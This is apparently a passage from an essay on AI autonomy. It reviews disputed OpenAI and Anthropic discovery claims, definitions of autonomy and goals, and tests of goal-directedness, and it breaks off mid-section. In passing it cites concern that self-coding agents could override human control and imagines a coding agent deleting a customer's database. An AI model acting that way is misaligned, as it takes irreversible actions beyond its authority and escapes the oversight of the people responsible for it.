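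Only about 42% of the main results have a proof in Lean. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. The unchecked proofs are much weaker evidence than the five Erdős solutions until mathematicians have read more of them.

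A Lean proof doesn't settle everything either. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not match the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean version probably does solve the problem, and OpenAI says the model may have found two different proofs. Two mathematicians working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, also alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which the company denied. If they were right, the proof could still be valid, but it would be poor evidence that the model had solved the problem without their ideas.

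In late October, OpenAI made the more doubtful claim that it had proved that Yang-Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, exists in a mathematically rigorous sense. It first gave the 1,147-page proof only to a committee of five physicists, who released it in November. Peter Woit of Columbia University, in *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, called the announcement a publicity stunt and found few of the new ideas that he thinks the problem needs. He added that the committee's assessments of the basic theory mainly check that the Lean version agrees with the written claims. A computer can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but physicists still have to decide whether the theorem states what they wanted to prove.

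Some later results have stronger support. On 23 November, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof of a 1979 conjecture that some easily described calculations have no efficient method. The standard example is the permanent of a matrix, which has almost the same formula as the determinant but appears far harder to compute. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*, both proofs come with Lean versions, and Anthropic's passed three independently written checkers. Nobody had yet documented a full check by human mathematicians. Root.cz also reports that several of the new results use a common framework based on the geometry of tensors, generalisations of matrices. If mathematicians confirm this, the models will have contributed a method as well as answers.

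### A disputed discovery in biology

Biology has no equivalent of Lean, and it can be hard to establish who knew something first. In September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that its model Claude had discovered a new enzyme system with "only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool, and its discovery began with an odd pattern of repeats in bacterial DNA.

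Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that about 950 Claude agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme, and selected 20 for closer study. One agent noticed a row of short DNA repeats in viruses that infect bacteria. The repeats were next to two genes, one for a known enzyme and one for a protein of unknown function. Anthropic says the agents decided which leads to follow, while people wrote the initial instructions and did the laboratory experiments.

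The claimed discovery is narrower than the announcement might suggest. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* notes that earlier studies had already identified the enzyme, which copies RNA into DNA. Anthropic says the arrangement around the enzyme, including the repeats and the second protein, is new. Nobody knows yet what the system does, and other scientists had not reviewed the results when Anthropic published them. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also acknowledged that a Stanford team had independently described a similar but distinct system.

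A more serious challenge came from a University of Copenhagen researcher, who doubted that Claude had made the discovery independently. He said that his group had been sharing its research with Claude and that Claude's finding matched the group's own work, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

The match alone doesn't show whether the agents made the discovery independently. If the group's conversations had reached the model, through training or in some other way, Claude might have repeated their idea, in which case the discovery would be people's work presented as a machine's. If not, the agents could have found the pattern in the DNA database, where anyone could have looked for it. Repeating the search with a model that had certainly never received the group's work would be a fair test. Until someone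 does this, the enzyme system is weak evidence that AI can discover things on its own, even if the system turns out to be important.

### Who still chooses the problem

The strong version of the aggregation argument fails even without the enzyme example. AlphaGo Zero surpassed human players without learning from their games, and Astra, which did learn from people's writing, proved things that no one had known. Astra may have used only published methods, but many good papers by human mathematicians also use only published methods.

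All these systems still rely on human work, but we can infer little from that about what they can do. For AlphaGo Zero, people supplied only the rules, the program and the computers.

The third version, that people choose the problems and the measure of success, fits the evidence much better. Bloom picked the 68 conjectures and decided which solutions would be worth having. OpenAI judged which of its model's results were significant enough to publish, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Anthropic's scientists told the agents what to look for. Adamczewski and Bloom stress that their test measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them, and that mathematicians admired Erdős as much for his questions as for his theorems.

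Infobae reports that several mathematicians told *Scientific American* they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions in the October release, because the questions were so specific or contradicted what experts believed. They suggested that the model had posed these problems itself. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine on this point.

Solving a problem can also involve choosing which other problems to solve. The mathematician Daniel Litt, whom Adamczewski and Bloom quote, finds it harder to discover which intermediate statements a proof needs than to prove them. Erdős's conjecture about sums concerned only sets of whole numbers, and Astra turned it into a problem about matrices. To disprove the conjecture, Astra then had to construct ever larger matrices whose determinants shrink towards zero.

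## What would a tool need in order to count as autonomous?

GPT-6 Astra worked out its own way to disprove Erdős's conjecture about sums, but people had chosen the conjecture. Astra was autonomous during this work if autonomy means working without help, but not if it means having aims of one's own. Engineers, lawmakers, cognitive scientists and philosophers have used the word for at least six different requirements. Roughly from the least to the most demanding, these are running without supervision, choosing one's own means, relying on one's own experience, generating one's own goals, having something at stake, and governing oneself by reasons that one can revise.

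### Working without supervision

Engineers usually use "autonomy" to mean operational autonomy, the extent to which a system runs without human involvement. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, rank AI agents by how much they leave the user to do. They imagine a user who asks an agent to help them understand how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out. The agent's developers could set it up in five ways, all with the same model, tools and computer.

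| Level | User's role | How the research gets done |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search terms, or summarises a report when the user asks. |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work. The user can take over the agent's part at any time. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent does the work but asks the user which topics to explore and whether its references are reliable. |
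| 4 | Approver | The agent contacts the user only when it needs something like a password, or approval for the format of the report. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report. The user can read its activity log and switch it off, but cannot steer it. |

Autonomy in this sense doesn't measure ability, because the agent's abilities are the same at every level. Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. By "intention" they mean only whatever prompts the action, so that the word can apply to machines. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it does sums in the background all day and nobody checks them. An agent that can browse the web and run code but keeps asking its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

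Even an agent at level 5, the highest level of autonomy on this scale, starts from a user's request. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes that request, which could be another AI system. A level 5 agent could therefore work for a month with nobody watching and still be doing only what it was told.

European law requires even less. The EU's AI Act defines an AI system partly by its "varying levels of autonomy". The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain the phrase using the Act's preamble, which requires "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and some ability to operate without human intervention. A thermostat meets both conditions, but the Act excludes simple thermostats because they cannot infer how to produce their outputs. Under *Recital 12* of the preamble, an AI system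 must be able to do this, and a system that only follows rules written by people does not qualify.

According to the same passage, a system's objectives may differ from its intended purpose. For example, a bookshop might install a recommendation system to help customers find books they will enjoy, while the system's objective is to get as many clicks as possible. The system then works against the shop's purpose, but it didn't choose its objective, just as a badly set thermostat doesn't choose the temperature.

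*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) uses "fully autonomous" mainly for systems that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance, because such systems could override human control. This definition requires much more than running unattended, but it still concerns how much control people have, not whether the system has goals of its own.

### Choosing the means

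A thermostat can only turn the heating on or off. Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings, two computer scientists, asked more of a software agent in 1995. As Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Active Inference*, their "weak" definition of agency has four parts. The agent runs independently, communicates with people, responds to what it perceives, and acts in pursuit of goals instead of merely reacting. Their "strong" definition adds features such as knowledge, belief, intention, obligation and emotion. (Neither has anything to do with Searle's strong and weak AI.)

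Wooldridge and Jennings used "autonomy" to mean only running independently, and called the pursuit of goals "pro-activeness". Many people would expect an autonomous system to have both. A calendar program that warns its user about two overlapping meetings is reacting, while a pro-active one might detect that the user's flight lands too late for a meeting and suggest another time without being asked to check.

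People often want a machine to choose the means because they can't do so themselves. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2026) gives the example of a driverless taxi, which works out how to reach the destination a passenger gives it. The taxi would be useless to most passengers if they had to specify every action needed to get there, and it has no time to consult anyone when it must avoid an accident.

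Whether a system chooses the means also affects how people assign responsibility. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave about 160 people one of three versions of a story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts. Participants rated, from 0 to 100, how much the user and the AI had each caused the harm.

| Who chose what | User's score | AI's score |
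|---|---|---|
| The user asked for money and told the AI to hack accounts | 82 | 62 |
| The user asked for money and the AI chose to hack accounts | 51 | 80 |
| The AI decided to seek money, to gain influence, and chose to hack accounts | 48 | 78 |

The AI's score rose when it chose the means, but letting it choose the goal as well made no significant further difference. People may care more about who chooses the means than about who chooses the goal, or participants may simply have held whoever chose the crime responsible, since hacking was the illegal part of every version. A story with a harmful goal and innocent means could give a different result. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instructions and a person did the hacking, participants judged the person more causal whether or not they had chosen the means. The scores therefore reflect different attitudes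 to people and machines as well as judgements about autonomy.

### Relying on one's own experience

In their textbook, Russell and Norvig instead hold that a system lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge rather than its own perceptions. They imagine a clockmaker who knows when a clock's owner will fly to Australia and builds in a mechanism that moves the hands at the right moment. The clock would show the correct time on arrival, but the intelligence would belong to the clockmaker. Block made the same point about his conversation machine, whose programmers had done all the thinking in advance.

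Animals can also lack this kind of autonomy. Russell and Norvig describe a dung beetle that fetches a ball of dung to plug the entrance to its nest. If somebody takes the ball away on the way there, the beetle still goes through the motions of plugging the nest without it. The beetle acts without supervision, but its routine works only in the conditions it evolved for.

Chai and Railton similarly describe a kind of autonomy that grows as a system's outputs depend less on particular human data. AlphaZero has a lot of it because it learned from its own games. Language models are harder to classify. Russell and Norvig contrast the designer's knowledge with the machine's own experience, but a language model learns mostly from text that its designers didn't write and that mostly records other people's experience.

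One way to judge whether a tool is autonomous is to ask what happens when the knowledge it started with is wrong. If a coding agent gets an error message because a command has changed, it can try another command, so for the rest of that task it relies on its own experience. But unless someone saves what it found out, it will make the same mistake in the next task.

### Generating goals

The computer scientists Michael Luck and Mark d'Inverno proposed in 1995 that an autonomous agent must generate its own goals. In their scheme, anything that serves a goal is an agent, even if the goal belongs to someone else. A cup is an agent while somebody uses it to hold tea. An autonomous agent also has motivations, which are desires or preferences that lead it to adopt goals. Hunger, for example, is a motivation that may produce the goal of getting lunch.

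By this definition, a warehouse robot that fetches whatever the staff order is not autonomous, however cleverly it plans its route. It would come closer if it had a standing preference for a full battery and went to the charger on its own when the battery ran low. But an engineer could produce that behaviour with a single rule, much like a thermostat's. Luck and d'Inverno require the goals to arise inside the system, but the motivations behind them can come from outside.

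Research on agents' goals usually takes the goals, or the motivations behind them, as given, according to *Software Agents with Concerns of their Own* (2015). The paper proposes a way for a program without goals to acquire some. The program follows its rules, notices that it behaves as if it were aiming at something, and then adopts that thing as a goal. For example, a programmer might give a solar-powered cleaning robot rules that happen to keep it near a window. The robot could work out that it behaves as if it wanted sunlight, adopt sunlight as a goal, which the programmer may never have thought of, and start pushing aside chairs that block the light.

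*Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) describes how an agent develops new goals while pursuing the ones it already has. Someone out hunting, for example, might learn that there are fish nearby and look for fish next time as well. The paper calls a system "autonomous" if it pursues the goals it was given, and reserves "agent" for one that also develops new goals. Luck and d'Inverno use the two words almost the other way round. For them, every autonomous system is an agent, but many agents are not autonomous.

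The hunter may be interested in fish only as a new way to satisfy hunger. Fishing becomes a separate end if he comes to enjoy it and keeps doing it when he has plenty of food. A coding agent creates many intermediate goals, such as reproducing a bug before fixing it, but normally drops them once the task is finished. It therefore has little goal autonomy, which is the extent to which a system originates or revises its own ends.

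### Having something at stake

In 2009, Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde, who study minds and artificial life, proposed a definition of minimal agency that a bacterium meets. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Wissuchek and Zschech, 2025) summarises its three conditions: an agent is distinct from its surroundings, it can initiate interactions with them, and its behaviour follows goals or norms. In the original account, these norms must come from the agent's own way of existing, not from a designer or observer.

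A bacterium such as *E. coli* keeps swimming in roughly the same direction while the concentration of sugar rises. When the concentration falls, it tumbles and swims in a new direction. The sugar powers the chemical processes that build and repair the bacterium, including the parts it swims with. If it keeps failing to find food, those processes stop and it dies. Swimming towards sugar is therefore better for the bacterium than swimming away, even if nobody has any use for bacteria. By contrast, if a house freezes because its thermostat failed, that is bad only for the people who wanted the house warm.

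Wissuchek and Zschech combine this definition with one by Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders, who require an agent to interact with its environment, operate without direct outside control, and learn. But they count any guidance by objectives as a norm, even when users supply the objectives. They conclude that large models meet all the conditions more fully than earlier kinds of AI. This follows from their version of the definition, but that version leaves out what distinguished the bacterium from the thermostat.

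### Governing oneself by reasons

"Autonomy" comes from the Greek words for "self" and "law". For Immanuel Kant, a person is autonomous when she acts on a principle she gives herself as a rational being. Someone who keeps a promise only because she fears punishment is not acting autonomously. By this standard, bacteria have no autonomy, and people often act less autonomously than they think.

Harry Frankfurt's 1971 work on free will is less strict than Kant's, and later philosophers have used it to explain autonomy. Frankfurt observed that people have desires about their own desires. An addict may want a drug and also want that craving not to control what he does. If he takes the drug anyway, he acts on a desire he rejects. Frankfurt called a creature that doesn't care which of its desires wins a "wanton". *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025)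 illustrates the idea with food. A dog may just eat when hungry, but a person can notice that anxiety makes her eat, decide that it shouldn't, and adopt a rule for dinner.

In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith draws a related distinction between reckoning and judgment. Reckoning is calculation with representations, which computers do extremely well. Judgment also requires a commitment to the world that the representations are about, and responsibility for getting it right. For example, a hospital program that schedules operations from patients' records can find the best time for an operation, but a nurse may notice that the record describes a different patient and stop the operation. Programmers could add a check for mismatched records, but Smith would regard it as more reckoning, because the program still wouldn't care what happened to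 the patient.

This makes Smith's requirement hard to apply. If programmers can add a check for every mistake a caring nurse would catch, a program might eventually behave just like her, and Smith would need other evidence that it lacked judgment.

The Kantian approach deals well with people who work for others. Wilson and colleagues write that an action performed on behalf of someone else is not fully autonomous, because it conforms to the other person's beliefs and desires. That would make most employees less than fully autonomous at work. A Kantian can say instead that a nurse who follows a doctor's plan acts autonomously if she has considered the reasons for it and accepts them.

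### Profiles instead of a ladder

A system doesn't have to meet the six requirements in order. A bacterium has something at stake but hardly chooses its means, and AlphaZero learned from its own games but generates no goals of its own. Even operational autonomy depends on the situation. Wilson and colleagues point out that a robot may need no help on an orderly factory floor but a lot in a crowded public place, or may navigate by itself while relying on people for its goals.

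Several authors therefore describe a system with a profile of separate scores. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use four dimensions, each with levels from 0 to 5:

- Autonomy is how far the system can act without outside direction or control. They adapted its levels from those for self-driving cars.
- Efficacy depends on how much the system can change and on where it acts. A system with limited powers in the physical world gets the same score, 3, as one with intermediate powers that it can exercise only through people.
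- Goal complexity ranges from pursuing one simple goal to balancing many sub-goals and, at the top, generating new goals.
- Generality is the range of tasks that the system can do.

They score four systems, all of which are now old or have changed since:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
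| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

A single ranking would hide how systems differ across the four dimensions. The Waymo car is more autonomous than Claude but less general, while AlphaGo is more autonomous than ChatGPT-3.5 but scores lower on the other three. Giving a model new tools can also change its profile. *Agentic profiles for effective AI governance* (2026), published in *Nature*, uses the same four dimensions.

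A weakness of the goal complexity scale is that its top level combines two different abilities, generating one's own goals and interpreting vague instructions. A caterer asked for "something nice for forty people" has to interpret a vague goal, but the goal is still the customer's. A bacterium would score near the bottom for complexity, even though nobody assigned its goal. To distinguish tools from autonomous systems, a profile needs to score the origin of goals separately from their complexity.

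Other profiles use different dimensions. Chai and Railton list representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning, learning and autonomy, which they treat as the ability to use the other six without outside control. Their examples of agents with low profiles include a sponge larva, which swims towards light and finds somewhere on a reef to settle, and a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (Ranisch and Salloch, 2026) describes a profile by the philosopher Leonard Dung that consists of goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality (the ability to act for reasons).

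Profiles avoid false rankings, but somebody still has to decide which dimensions matter. A regulator who wants to know whether a car can drive without a human on standby needs its autonomy score and has no reason to care whether it originates its own ends. Someone asking whether the car is more than a tool needs to know whether it originates its own ends, and can ignore the autonomy score.

### Six systems compared

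The table applies the six requirements to four machines, a bacterium and a person. The chess program is one that taught itself to play, like AlphaZero.

| System | Runs unattended | Chooses means | Relies on own experience | Generates goals | Has something at stake | Governs itself by reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Machine translator | Yes, once it has a text | Only the wording | Disputed | No | No | No |
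| Chess program | Yes, during a game | Yes, within the rules | Yes, in training | No | No | No |
| Coding agent | Yes, for hours | Yes | Partly | Only sub-goals | No | Disputed |
| Bacterium | Yes | Barely | Barely | Disputed | Yes | No |
| Employee | Often | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The machine translator learned from examples of human translators' work instead of its designer's rules, so it relied on their experience, not its own. It normally gets no feedback on whether a reader understood its translation, so it doesn't learn from the results of its own work. The chess program did learn from the results of its own games. Deep Blue would get a "no" in that column, because people supplied most of its knowledge of chess.

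A bacterium compares the sugar around it now with the sugar a few seconds ago, so it uses only a few seconds of experience. Evolution supplied the rule for what to do next, as it supplied the dung beetle's routine. Whether the bacterium generates goals depends on what "generate" means. No user gave it the goal of finding sugar, but it has no range of motivations that could produce different goals as its circumstances change, so Luck and d'Inverno's definition fits it only loosely.

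The employee's row describes what she is able to do, not what her job allows. A trainee surgeon works under constant supervision, so she has less operational autonomy in the operating theatre than the thermostat does, but she is not more of a tool than the thermostat. Running unattended therefore can't be what separates an autonomous system from a tool, even though engineers measure this kind of autonomy most often.

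The last column is the hardest to fill in for a coding agent. If a user asks it to write software for stealing passwords, it may refuse and give a good explanation of why the software would harm people. A sceptic would say that it is following its developers' standards, because they trained it to refuse such requests. The same argument would apply to the employee, whose parents and teachers trained her not to steal.

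### Whose goals are they?

The main objection to calling a machine a tool because its goals come from its makers is that people's goals also come from outside them. Evolution gave an employee hunger and a liking for company, her parents taught her to work hard, and her manager told her what to do on Monday. If goals that came from outside a person belonged to someone else, nobody would have any goals of their own.

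A machine's makers have a purpose in mind and evolution has none, but this difference does little to separate tools from autonomous systems, because parents can also have a purpose. Suppose a couple have a daughter so that somebody will run the family farm, and they bring her up to want this. They planned her goal much as an engineer might, but that doesn't make her their tool.

A better reply is that the daughter can revise the goal. She might find that she cares more about medicine than farming, and leave. Chai and Railton note that people currently set the goals of most AI systems, which are free only to form sub-goals and carry out plans, whereas agents in nature can also change their end goals. They suggest that this ability makes an agent more flexible. Fixed responses take less thought and work well in familiar situations, but they make it harder to adapt when circumstances change.

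To count as autonomous, a system must change its goals in response to reasons. A program that picked a new goal at random every morning would not be governing itself. But the daughter's reasons depend on other things she values, such as helping sick people, and those values also came from somewhere. If she had to revise them too before any of her goals could be her own, she would need further values to judge them by, and so on without end. The philosopher Gary Watson raised a similar problem for Frankfurt in 1975. A desire about one's desires is still just a desire, so it isn't clear why it should be any more the person's own than the craving is.

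The reply holds if nobody has to revise everything at once. Otto Neurath, an Austrian philosopher, compared knowledge to a ship that sailors have to rebuild at sea, replacing one plank while they stand on the others. The daughter can likewise question her loyalty to the farm while relying on her concern for the sick, and perhaps question that concern later. On this view, an agent is more autonomous the more of its aims it can revise, and an aim can become its own even if it came from somebody else.

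This reply therefore separates people from present machines only by degree, and it doesn't rule out an autonomous machine. A coding agent can already point out that the user's request would make a program worse and suggest a different aim, but the user normally makes the final decision. If its developers dislike the kind of objection it raises, they can retrain it, which might remove its tendency to object. Schools change children too, but a pupil can argue with her teacher, ignore the lesson or decide years later that it was wrong.

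Another reply is that people bear the consequences of their goals. If the daughter chooses the wrong career, she is the one who will be poor or bored. If a coding agent deletes a customer's database, the customer loses the data and the software company may lose the customer, but the agent can start its next task unaffected. When Knight Capital's software lost $440 million, the firm bore the loss. By the same reasoning, a bacterium might have a goal of its own because it dies if its method of finding food fails, even though evolution supplied that method.

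Engineers could try to give a machine something to lose. For example, a trading program might have to pay for its own computing, and its owner would delete it if it ran out of money. On Barandiaran and colleagues' account, the program would still differ from a bacterium, which constantly rebuilds the body it acts with. The program does nothing to produce the computers it runs on, and its owner could restore it from a copy. A machine that maintained its own hardware and had no backup would be more like a bacterium. Many people would add that deletion can't be bad for something that feels nothing. But nobody has good evidence that bacteria feel anything either, so anyone who counts bacteria as autonomous has to explain what is at stake for them without appealing to feelings.

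Bearing the consequences can explain why an outcome is good or bad for someone, but it doesn't make the goal that person's own. An enslaved person may suffer for failing at a task, but the task still serves the owner's ends. A woman of ninety who leaves her money to build a library won't live to see whether it succeeds, but the aim is still hers. The enslaved person can reject the owner's ends even when he has no power to escape them. A trading program that couldn't question the aim of making money couldn't reject it, however much it had to lose.

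## Can a test tell an agent from a tool?

A trading program may pursue profit effectively even if it can't question that aim. Whether a system has any goals at all is a separate question, and researchers have designed tests for it. Most build on the American philosopher Daniel Dennett's proposal that a system has goals to the extent that we can predict its behaviour better by crediting it with goals than by describing it mechanically. These tests can distinguish some agents from mere mechanisms, but the result depends on what the tester counts as part of the system, and none of them shows whose goal the system is pursuing.

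### Dennett's intentional stance

Dennett described several ways of predicting what something will do. Someone who takes the physical stance uses the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. Someone who takes the design stance relies on what the thing was built to do. For example, the owner of an alarm clock can expect it to ring at seven without knowing anything about its circuits. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent and works out what such an agent would do, given certain beliefs and desires.

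*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples: a stone, a thermostat and a game-playing computer. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone's path is a parabola, but saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't. The paper's example of a game-playing computer is the network in AlphaGo that proposes moves. A full mechanical description of it would be an enormous list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a lot. The thermostat is a borderline case because "if the room is colder than the setting, turn on the heating" and "keep the room close to the setting" are about equally simple and predict the same behaviour.

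Searle would object that this shows only when it is useful to treat a machine as if it had goals. He may be right, but someone who plays against AlphaGo or works beside a robot still needs to know when that is useful.

### Comparing an agent with a device

Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. They describe a "device" by a rule that gives its response to each input, and an "agent" by a goal, together with the assumption that it usually does what serves the goal best. They give the two hypotheses equal odds at the start, then apply Bayes' rule to the observed behaviour:

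P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

Each probability on the right is an average over many possible goals or rules. A hypothesis is therefore penalised if only one of its thousands of possible rules fits the behaviour.

In an invented example, a cleaning robot takes ten steps, each in one of four directions, and every step is the best one for reaching its charger. Under the agent hypothesis, the robot's goal is equally likely to be the charger or any of three other places, and it takes the best step toward that goal 90% of the time. The probability of this walk is then about ¼ × 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or 0.087.

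On the device hypothesis, the robot follows a table that lists one direction for each kind of situation, such as a wall ahead, and it obeys the table 90% of the time. If it met four kinds of situation on its way, there are 4<sup>4</sup> = 256 possible tables. Suppose one of them fits the whole walk. The probability is then about 0.9<sup>10</sup>/256, or 0.0014, and Bayes' rule gives

0.087 / (0.087 + 0.0014) ≈ 0.98

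The robot is 98% likely to be an agent. But if it had faced only one kind of situation, there would be just four possible tables. The walk would have a probability of 0.087 under both hypotheses, so the robot would be 50% likely to be an agent, as for Dennett's thermostat.

Orseau and colleagues tried their method on a triangle that moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device hypothesis made its path hundreds of millions of times more probable than the agent hypothesis did. When it went straight to a balloon, the method favoured the agent hypothesis by about 900 to 1. The method also favoured the agent hypothesis when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away, so an agent doesn't have to be efficient to pass.

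Other results depended on which explanations the researchers had allowed. In one run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another, which looked like an agent's path only if the calculation allowed for a change of goal. The method has only two options, agent and device, so it rated random moves as 92% likely to be a device's, even though neither hypothesis predicted them well.

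Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, point out two further weaknesses. If a system makes only a single yes-or-no choice, any description of its behaviour is already short, so there is little to compare. The method also considers only what a system actually does, and a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water as well as anything trying to stop it could.

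### Reversing the heater

To rule out such accidents, Kenton and colleagues ask what a system would do if its actions had different effects. The rock would stay where it is even if the pipe were wider. A company that sets its prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. On their definition, the company is an agent because it would adapt in this way, and the rock isn't.

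They illustrate the test with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it intends only 75% of the time and slips the opposite way the other 25%. If it tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it tries to go left, the chance is 0.30. Now suppose the experimenters make the ice so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way 75% of the time. Trying to go left becomes the better choice, and a mouse that has learned about the new ice will switch. So would a mouse that learned that the cheese was now usually on the left.

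A further experiment can distinguish the mouse's goal from its means of reaching it. If the experimenters stop the mouse's position from affecting whether it gets cheese, the mouse has no reason to respond to changes in the ice, which shows that its position was only a means. But if they had left the cheese out of their model, they would have concluded that the mouse was aiming for a position.

Kenton and colleagues also apply the test to a thermostat. Suppose someone alters the heater so that it cools the room. When the room gets cold, the thermostat still switches the heater on and leaves it on as the room gets colder, so it fails the test. But if its designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would have built the thermostat differently. Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its designers together as an agent because the combination does adapt.

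A controller that learns could pass the test without help from its designers. Suppose it switches the heater on and off, measures the change in temperature each time, and averages its last ten readings. Before the change, the heater warmed the room by half a degree a minute. After six minutes of cooling at the same rate, six of the readings are −0.5 and four are +0.5, so the average is −0.1. The controller now treats the heater as a cooler, leaving it off when the room is cold and turning it on when the room is too warm.

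| What counts as the system | What happens after the change | Agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Goes on cooling a cold room | No |
| Thermostat and its designers | The designers, if they know, build it differently | Yes |
| Controller that learns | Makes the room colder for a few minutes, then corrects itself | Yes |
| The same controller with its learning switched off | Goes on cooling a cold room | No |

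The thermostat is the same object in the top two rows, and only the boundary around the system differs. Similarly, in reinforcement learning, Kenton and colleagues classify the training process as an agent, because it would produce different behaviour if actions had different effects, but usually not the trained program, because its parameters no longer change. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

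A coding agent doesn't fit neatly into either category. Its parameters stay fixed, but it can adapt within a task. If somebody swapped the effects of two commands, it might notice from the output and switch how it used them. It would then pass the test until the task ended.

The causal test addresses a better question than the comparison between agents and devices, but it is harder to carry out. Kenton and colleagues prove that their method identifies agents correctly only under strong assumptions, including that every agent always makes the best possible choice and that experimenters can alter every relevant cause and effect. Both assumptions hold for a mouse in a three-square puzzle, but neither holds for an AI system working on the open internet.

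### A score instead of a verdict

Kenton and colleagues' test sorts systems into agents and non-agents. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, give a score instead. They start with a possible goal and imagine a range of agents that pursue it with more or less success but otherwise act as randomly as possible. They find the imagined agent that best predicts the observed behaviour, and measure how much better it predicts than pure chance:

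score = average of log *p*(action taken) − log(1/*n*)

Here *p* is the probability that the best-fitting agent gives to the action, and *n* is the number of available actions. For a single decision, *p* has the same form as the Bradley-Terry formula for raters' choices:

*p*(*a*) = e<sup>β*U*(*a*)</sup> / Σ e<sup>β*U*(*b*)</sup>

*U* is how well an action serves the goal, the sum covers all available actions *b*, and β is how reliably the imagined agent picks better actions.

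In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right and goes towards it 80% of the time. If getting the cheese counts as +1 and missing it as −1, the best fit is β = log 2, which also gives 80%. The average log probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Choosing at random gives log ½ = −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that ignored the cheese would score 0, and one that always went towards it would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

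The score measures how much evidence each decision provides. After ten decisions, the goal explains the perfect mouse's behaviour about 1,000 times better than chance does, but it typically explains the 80% mouse's behaviour only about 7 times better. Decisions provide less evidence when the goal is easy. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a small simulated world, even perfect behaviour scored lower, because many ways of moving would have reached it.

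A thermostat gets the maximum score on this measure because it always makes the better of its two choices for keeping the room close to its setting. With the heater reversed, it always makes the worse choice and still gets the maximum, because always missing a target is as unlikely by chance as always hitting it. MacDermott and colleagues mention a simple remedy, making the score negative for any system that does worse than chance. Even then, a correctly wired thermostat gets the maximum score but fails Kenton and colleagues' test. A high score shows that a system's behaviour fits a goal, but not that the system would find another way to reach the goal if the usual way stopped working.

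The score also depends on where the tester looks for goals. If the tester allows any goal at all, a system that always responds to the same input in the same way counts as perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that scoring a language model on the text it produces would reveal little. A low score can also mislead, because the system may be pursuing a goal that the tester didn't think to measure.

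### Language models with blocks and keys

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, avoided the first problem by giving models a task with a measurable result. They also wanted to separate a lack of ability from a failure to use it. They therefore compared what each model achieved with what it could have achieved by making full use of its abilities:

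goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result given its abilities − random result)

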